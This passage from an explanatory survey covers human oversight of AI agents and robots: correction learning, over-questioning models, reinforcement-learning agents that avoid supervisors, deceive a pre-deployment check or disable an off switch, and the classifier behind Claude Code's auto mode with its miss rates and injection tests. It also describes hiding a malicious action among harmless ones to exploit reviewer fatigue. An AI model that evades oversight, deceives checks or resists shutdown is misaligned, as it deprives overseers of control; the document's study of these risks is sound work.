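What the robot learns also depends on when the supervisor hands back control. If the supervisor keeps control after fixing the problem, the recording includes steps that the robot could already do. Suppose recordings of new takeovers make up a third of the training examples. If the supervisor spends half of each takeover on routine work, only a sixth of the examples show how to recover.

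In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), software determines when each takeover starts and ends. It compares the current camera images and the robot's proposed movements with a memory of successful runs, and calls the operator when the proposed movements repeatedly fail to match the current phase of the task. During the takeover, the robot's policy keeps proposing movements in the background. The software returns control once these match any phase in the memory, not only the phase where the takeover began, because the operator may have finished part of the task.

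Tang and Zhi tested this on seven tasks with two robot arms, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The table shows the average results after two rounds of corrections.

| Training data | Success rate | Additional operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Corrections, with the operator choosing when to switch | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
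| Corrections, with the software choosing when to switch | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage over manual switching to returning control to the robot promptly, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of better-timed takeovers. Manual switching also did slightly better on two of the seven tasks. In a separate test, removing the check on the robot's proposed movements made handbacks less reliable, because the scene could look normal again before the robot was ready to continue. Handing back control too early may lead to another failure, and doing so too late adds routine steps to the training data.

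### Corrections to language-model agents

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small language models that asked too many questions. In each test, a model received a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and had to act or ask a question. When only one item fitted the request, four of the five models asked a needless question in more than 80% of cases.

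The overseer in these experiments was a set of rules, not a person. The rules had access to the right answer and issued a correction whenever a model asked needlessly. Two people, one of them an author, judged samples of the episodes and agreed closely with the rules. The experiments therefore show what models learn from consistent, correct feedback. Real supervisors, who may be tired or mistaken, would provide worse data.

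Training Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the corrections reduced the overseer's workload by 78% to 86%. But the model also asked 11 to 14 fewer necessary questions out of about 100. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, it repeated a question the user had already answered, which it had never done before training. With the same kind of training, the other four models met all the researchers' criteria in nine of ten runs.

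Zavattari and colleagues also tried training only the layers of each model that controlled the decision to ask. This worked in all three runs on Qwen, but it made another model, gemma-2-2b, stop asking questions even when the request was ambiguous. A model corrected to act on a clear request could learn either to act when the request is clear or to always act. Developers can tell which it learned only by testing it on ambiguous requests.

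A correction doesn't show what caused the mistake either. In four of the five models, the internal activity already distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones, even when the model asked a needless question. Changing this signal had almost no effect on the decision in the two models where the researchers tried it, so training these models to recognise ambiguity better probably wouldn't have helped.

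Sometimes the cause of an agent's mistake is outside the model. In an earlier version of the experiment, three models asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes after they had already received an answer. In the two models that the researchers retested, the problem disappeared once the software included the agent's earlier question in the text the agent read. Training the models on corrections for this fault would have taught them to compensate for a bug in the surrounding software.

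A language-model agent can also use a correction without any training. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot, their software added to the model's next prompt its last output and the robot's positions when a person took over and when they returned control. After a person had taken over two or three times for the same type of failure, that failure largely stopped. The success rate for attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0% to 50%. The correction lasts only while its text stays in the prompt, so it can be lost when the software summarises a long conversation, as apparently happened with the instruction to Summer Yue's email agent.

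Plain instructions don't always work, however. When Zavattari and colleagues told Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions, interventions rose in all three tests, in one from 67 to 80. An example of a specific correction may help a model more than a general rule, although the two experiments used very different models and tasks.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Training with rewards raises a further question, which is whether an agent will learn to avoid its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt study this with the model described earlier, which they call a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The modified version adds the function that can change the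 agent's actions:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π

The gate formula given at the start is one such function. The function can also depend on the whole policy, for instance if a supervisor tests the agent in simulation before allowing it to act.

Several training objectives lead to the same best policy in an ordinary decision process, but they lead to different policies when a supervisor can change the agent's action. Direct reward maximization, used in methods such as evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. Because overrides affect the reward, policies trained this way adapt to them.

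Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = reward for a in s + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

The function P does not appear in this formula. When a supervisor replaces an action, Q-learning credits the result to the action that ran, so a bad result doesn't count against the action the agent chose. Its estimates of future reward are calculated as if the agent's best next action will be carried out, so they don't account for later overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the same values as it would without overrides, provided that every action is carried out infinitely often in every state.

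A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the next action under the current policy instead of the best next action. When actions can be overridden, one version, Virtual Sarsa, uses the next action the agent would choose, and ends up ignoring overrides as Q-learning does. The other, Empirical Sarsa, uses the next action that actually happens, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action.

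### The short route and the unsupervised route

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a longer route for a reward of 8. A supervisor watches the short route and, half the time, replaces the robot's action with a stop, which gives a reward of 0. Nobody supervises the longer route.

A reward maximizer values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it takes the unsupervised route and earns 8. Q-learning attributes the zeros to stopping, so it still values the short route at 10. It takes that route, accepts the overrides and earns an average of 5. If p is the chance of an override, the reward maximizer avoids supervision when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 8, which is when p is more than 20%.

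Empirical Sarsa's choice depends on when the override comes. The table shows the undiscounted value of the short route if the supervisor replaces the robot's first action, and if the robot first enters a supervised street and the supervisor may stop it at the next step.

| Algorithm | Override of the first action | Override at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 10 |
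| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 5 |
| Reward maximization | 5 | 5 |

An agent takes the unsupervised route wherever the value is below 8.

Whether Q-learning is indifferent to overrides depends on which action the software records. If the log records that the robot took the short route even when the supervisor stopped it, Q-learning averages the tens and zeros to 5 and learns to avoid supervision too. Logging both the proposed and the executed action, as recommended earlier, lets developers choose which one to train on.

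Penalising overrides also removes the indifference. Suppose developers follow the idea behind RLIF and subtract 6 from the reward for any step that leads to an override. In the version with the supervised street, Q-learning then values entering the street at 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7, so the robot takes the unsupervised route. The robot can avoid the penalty by going where nobody intervenes, even though the penalty is meant to teach it to avoid mistakes.

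### From interruptions to deceiving the supervisor

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong introduced the study of safe interruptibility, which aims to keep interruptions during training from teaching an agent to avoid or seek them. They showed that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa meet this goal, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extended the result for Q-learning from interruptions to any change in the agent's actions. They also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2017), in which a program learned to filter out an agent's dangerous actions, but the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

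In their main experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave an agent a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Because the reward was flawed, cheating earned the agent more than doing the work (1 instead of 0 in the simulation, and 3 instead of 2 in reality). Before the real task, a supervisor checked how the agent's policy would behave in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3.

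Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that chose the real task and tried to cheat, but the supervisor caught them. Empirical Sarsa's agent cheated in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation, passed the check and then cheated in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The agent that deceived the supervisor earned the highest reward. The Q-learning agent's failed attempts to cheat made the flaw in the reward easy to see.

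Ignoring changes to its actions also has a drawback for the agent. In another test, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the whisky because these algorithms ignored the later loss of control. In a similar test with an off switch, agents trained with these two algorithms left the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. An algorithm that ignores supervisors' overrides when it learns will also ignore damage to the agent's controls, unless the designer treats the two differently in the training data.

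### What the theory leaves open

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small problems, in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every action in every state. A language model has far too many possible states for that. It generalises from a limited set of examples, so an override in one task can change its behaviour in others, and the theory doesn't predict how.

The training objective also differs, because developers often train language-model agents on the outcome of a whole run, which resembles reward maximization more than Q-learning. This suggests that training could favour agents that avoid supervision, but an agent would have to try avoiding it during training before a reward could reinforce that behaviour. The result would also depend on details such as whether the agent earns a reward for a task that a person rescued. Training an agent to imitate corrections gives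 it no reward for avoiding them, although it may still learn to avoid supervision in other parts of its training.

A language-model agent can also adapt to an override within a single run, because the override becomes part of the text it reads. If the researcher refuses a payment, the trip agent might look for a booking tool that needs no approval, even if its training never included a refusal. The earlier reports of models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism show that agents sometimes resist control, but they don't show whether overrides during training made this more or less likely.

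### Fewer interventions, but not always a better agent

Developers often take a fall in interventions as a sign of progress. But the number of interventions also depends on the supervisor. With e, h and f as before (the agent's error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of good decisions overridden),

interventions per decision = eh + (1 − e)f

The supervisor in the earlier example, with e at 10%, h at 0.6 and f at 0.05, intervened 105 times in 1,000 decisions. If that supervisor gets tired and h falls to 0.3 and f to 0.02, they intervene only 48 times. The agent is no better, but the supervisor now misses 70 errors instead of 40. Training on these records would make things worse if the developers counted every action that nobody corrected as a good one.

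Interventions can also fall because something other than the agent has changed. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an automated recovery system, AutoSERL, reduced the human intervention rate from 54.0% under HIL-SERL to 14.3%, but the robot's success rate also fell, from 83.7% to 73.7%. Their own system reduced the intervention rate to 0.8% and raised the success rate to 89.7%. It did so partly by letting other programs take over instead of a person, so its low intervention rate doesn't measure how much the robot could do alone. To measure that, the system regularly has the robot work for a period without automated help.

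Supervisors also miss failures in work they don't check. In one of Zavattari and colleagues' runs, the model failed 28 times in 200 episodes, but the overseer checked only some of the episodes and intervened 10 times. After training, interventions halved to 5, while failures fell by almost two thirds, to 10. The drop in interventions understated the improvement here, but would have overstated it if the remaining failures had shifted to episodes the overseer didn't check.

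A better test is to let the agent work without help on new cases and check every result. Ai and colleagues did this for their robots, and the high success rates confirm that the robots improved as takeover time fell 72% over four rounds. But the operators kept watching the robots even when they didn't intervene. Ai and colleagues did not measure that time, so total human work may have fallen by much less than 72%.

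## Where should limited human review be spent?

Nobody can read everything that busy agents do, so designers must choose which decisions reach a person. The evidence favours using automated checks for routine actions and reserving human review for plans, irreversible steps and finished work that can still be undone. But today's automated checks mainly screen for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and could easily allow an ordinary purchase that is wrong.

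| Design | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | Any error visible in a single prompt, while the reviewer is alert | More and more of the same errors as the reviewer tires |
| Ask only about costly or irreversible actions | Bad payments, deletions and messages | Small errors that add up, and dangerous actions that look routine |
| Review the plan | A mistaken goal, a missing requirement, a bad order of steps | Wrong details, and departures from the plan |
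| Let an automated check decide and escalate | Destructive actions, and actions beyond what the user asked for | Authorised actions that the user would not want |
| Review afterwards | Errors visible in the result | Irreversible actions, and errors that leave no visible trace |

### Asking about every action

Asking about every action would be the safest design if reviewers stayed equally alert all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if they tire. A program gave 125 coding actions a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action was

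reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to 70% by the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
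|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The gate wrongly allows some actions without review, but these mistakes do less harm than the extra fatigue from reviewing everything. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, whereas a person might after a break. The failure rates are high because the actions were deliberately difficult.

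An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a gate that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that sent 26% stopped the malicious action every time until there were about 100 harmless ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can reach this point, which it calls "oversight saturation," long before any failure reveals it.

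### Asking only about costly or irreversible actions

A prompt is worth sending if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

value of a prompt = chance the action is wrong × chance the supervisor catches it × loss avoided − cost of the interruption

Suppose 2% of the trip agent's actions are wrong, the researcher catches 60% of errors, and each prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the researcher's time. A prompt before a non-refundable hotel payment of 200 euros prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × 200 = 2.40 euros, so it is worthwhile. A prompt before saving a draft that costs 1 euro to redo prevents a loss of about 1 cent. (The formula ignores mistaken overrides, which would lower both values.)

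If the agent asks about everything and the researcher's catch rate falls to 10%, the hotel prompt prevents an average loss of only 40 cents, which is less than the prompt costs. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make a useful prompt no longer worth its cost.

Designers still have to decide which actions count as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing each of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. Reversibility is often easier to settle than risk. For example, a designer can find out whether an airline gives refunds.

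This design misses errors made in steps that don't require approval. If the trip agent copies the wrong conference dates into its notes, no prompt appears until it is about to pay for the flight. The researcher then sees a price and an airline, and may not think to check the dates. Software can also misidentify irreversible actions, because a single tool that runs commands can do anything from listing files to deleting them.

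### Reviewing the plan or the result

By reviewing a plan, a supervisor can correct many actions with one decision, before the agent carries any of them out. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. If the trip agent's plan is "fly to Lisbon on Monday evening", the researcher will probably remember the workshop and notice the mistake. If the plan is "book the cheapest suitable flight", the mistake stays hidden until the purchase.

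An agent may also depart from what a person approved. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 173 reruns of customer-service tasks in which the agent started with written guidance on avoiding its earlier mistakes. By the fifth tool call, only 71% of the runs had followed all of the guidance so far, and by the 13th, fewer than half had. A single violation counted against a run permanently, so this share could only fall. An agent could drift from an approved plan in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

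Little is known about how well plan review works in real projects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

Supervisors who review work after it is finished can see the whole result, and related changes are easier to judge together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once. This works for code, where the reviewer can compare versions and restore the old one, but not for payments or emails.

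The reviewer may also correct the wrong step. Fixing only the last visible problem will often leave its cause in place. Zhao and colleagues analysed 83 failed runs of simulated banking tasks, 78 of which included a wrong or missing action. In those 78, the first such error came a median of 4 required steps before the failure appeared, and in one case 26. On average, another 3.2 checks failed after the first error.

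### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive sessions and a configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original version, from March 2026. Each action goes through these steps:

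1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. The user's own narrow permissions also apply, but the software sets aside any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Every other action goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block it. In the first stage, it gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking.
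4. If the first stage flags the action, the model reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to evade the block. The run continues.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. If there is no screen on which to ask a person, it ends the run.

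The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, a protection that the analysts who adopted their agent's preferences did not have. Leaving out tool outputs makes it harder for an attacker to influence the classifier with planted text, but it also removes useful evidence. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

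Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using it. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the software prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The trip agent's Monday flight would probably pass a similar check. The researcher asked for a trip to Lisbon, so buying a ticket within the budget is authorised, and the request doesn't mention the workshop. Even if the agent had opened the organisers' email, a classifier that receives no tool outputs would not have access to its contents.

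### What the check misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions: safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted: allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from agents that were trying to help. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

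In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At these rates, the check blocks about 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones, so five in six blocks are false alarms. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the task. The two dangerous actions that get through never reach a person, because the software alerts a person after repeated blocks, not when it allows a doubtful action.

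The limit on refusals mainly stops an agent that keeps trying after being refused. If false alarms were independent, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions to accumulate twenty of them. But if each new attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). In practice, the classifier will often reject similar attempts for the same reason, which would make success less likely.

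The miss rate was lower in adversarial tests. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These figures include attacks that Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

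Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is less informative about auto mode than it appears, because the models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks switched off, when the average success rate was only 0.09%. A similar gate made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

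### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

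The difference may not be due to auto mode, because users chose their own mode. People working on important live systems may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked as well as auto mode.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear to differ in safety. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group end in serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. The difference would come entirely from how many harmless sessions the system flagged.

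Some biases could work in the other direction. Auto-mode sessions can run longer without a person, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the harm rate among all sessions, so readers can't estimate how large these effects are. The comparison fits the claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

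### Gates at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar design. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked.

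These percentages count different things, so they don't show a tenfold improvement. Allowlists and restricted environments cover most actions before the classifier runs, and when an action is blocked, the agent often tries a safer approach without involving the user. Gomes and McPeak also don't report how often dangerous actions get through. A system that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone, so a low interruption rate is good only if the system still stops dangerous actions.

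Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, which helps with commands that run a script. Anthropic's original design could examine a script only if the agent had written it during the session. But a classifier that opens files may also read instructions an attacker has planted in them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a classifier with a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI, routine actions inside the sandbox need no review, but requests to control other apps on the computer still go to the user.

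### Judgement at the prompt or in advance

Simon Willison, a software developer, doubts that AI-based checks can protect reliably, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Cursor's developers saw this in testing, where a case might pass six times and fail four. Willison prefers a sandbox that applies fixed limits to files and network connections. He also points out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages a project lists, even though an attacker may have tampered with one of them.

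A sandbox is more predictable, but somebody has to configure it for each new tool, and because its limits are fixed, it can permit actions the user didn't want. A sandbox that allows the trip agent to use an airline's website would allow it to buy any ticket there.

Another objection is that automated gates move human judgement from the moment of action to rules set in advance. In auto mode, these rules define which services the user trusts, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make. The person who writes them doesn't know what the agent will later propose. A mistaken rule also affects every action it covers, rather than the single action that a mistaken click usually affects.

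Many of the rules people want are also hard to turn into fixed permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared developers' security instructions for Claude Code with the tool's built-in controls. An automated analysis estimated that 16.6% of the instructions had a matching control, but human reviewers confirmed only about 35% of the matches in a sample. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. A language model can try to apply such a rule, but it will sometimes make mistakes.

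The main reply is that prompts answered by reflex offer little protection. A supervisor who clicks "approve" without reading is not exercising judgement at the moment of action, so an automated gate displaces none. Someone writing a rule, by contrast, can take an hour over it, consult colleagues and test it on old cases. Auto mode also blocks some categories of action, such as sending secrets to outside services, even if a user asks for an exception mid-task.

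This reply works only against careless approval. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". A reviewer would have to catch more than 83% of the 52 overeager actions to beat the classifier. The professional testers in the earlier study caught a far smaller share, though they saw different commands. A careful reviewer may also have information the classifier lacks, such as the time of a workshop, and a general comparison of catch rates doesn't capture that advantage.

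### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues argue that designers should also protect the reviewer's attention and skill. Their proposals address several problems:

| Problem | Proposals |
|---|---|
| The agent's recommendation sways the reviewer | Have reviewers record their own view first, or choose when to see the agent's |
| Prompts are easy to click through | Ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, or offer several options instead of yes or no |
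| There are too many prompts | Define what the agent may do alone, group related actions, and automate checks that need no judgement |
| Nobody notices that attention has dropped | Track review times and disagreements, and plant known errors ("canaries") |
| Reviewers get tired | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts |
| Skills fade | Have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and train them to recognise typical errors |
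| The reviewer benefits from approving | Give the review to somebody else, and remove targets that reward volume |

Canaries, or planted errors, are especially useful because they let a company measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from ordinary approval records. With 100 planted errors, a company could estimate this share to within about 10 percentage points. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may increase both catches and false alarms, as in the visual-search research.

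Other proposals have less support. The analysts' trial did not test asking for the reviewer's view first. Forced delays did not help in the visual-search experiments, so a delay may need to come with a question that makes the reviewer think.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these measures together. Breaks, rotation and canaries work even when reviewers don't realise their judgement has declined. However, tracking people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then try to look attentive, for example by leaving a prompt open longer before approving it. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

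Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations, which some people expect to solve the problem instead, can help. But they argue that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust. Their paper proposes and argues for a combination of measures, but does not test whether the combination works.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. A travel or coding assistant would usually fall outside this category, but an agent that screens job applicants would fall within it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

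- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements do not apply yet because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

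Article 14 will apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also remove machinery, including many industrial robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the EU's machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

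### Could each design comply?

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Each of the five designs could therefore be part of a compliant system, though none clearly meets the requirements alone.

| Design | What it contributes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | The power to refuse each action | Evidence that reviewers are paying attention |
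| Ask only about costly or irreversible actions | The power to refuse the most harmful actions | Monitoring and a stop control for everything else |
| Review the plan | The power to reject a course of action before it starts | A way to intervene once the agent is working |
| Automated check | Control over every action it covers | A person who can monitor the system, override its decisions and stop it |
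| Review afterwards | The power to reverse some results | A way to intervene while the system is in use |

The stop control needs particular care because ending an agent's process may leave a command running or a booking half finished, which might not be safe. A designer would have to test what happens when someone stops the agent during each kind of action.

The requirement on automation bias is only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, so a warning or a training course might satisfy it. But a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve the 60th prompt without reading it. The requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is stronger, and a company could use canaries to show whether they do.

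Companies have little official guidance on how much evidence is enough. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. But as of October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published for high-risk systems, and the others were still in development, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border or asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.
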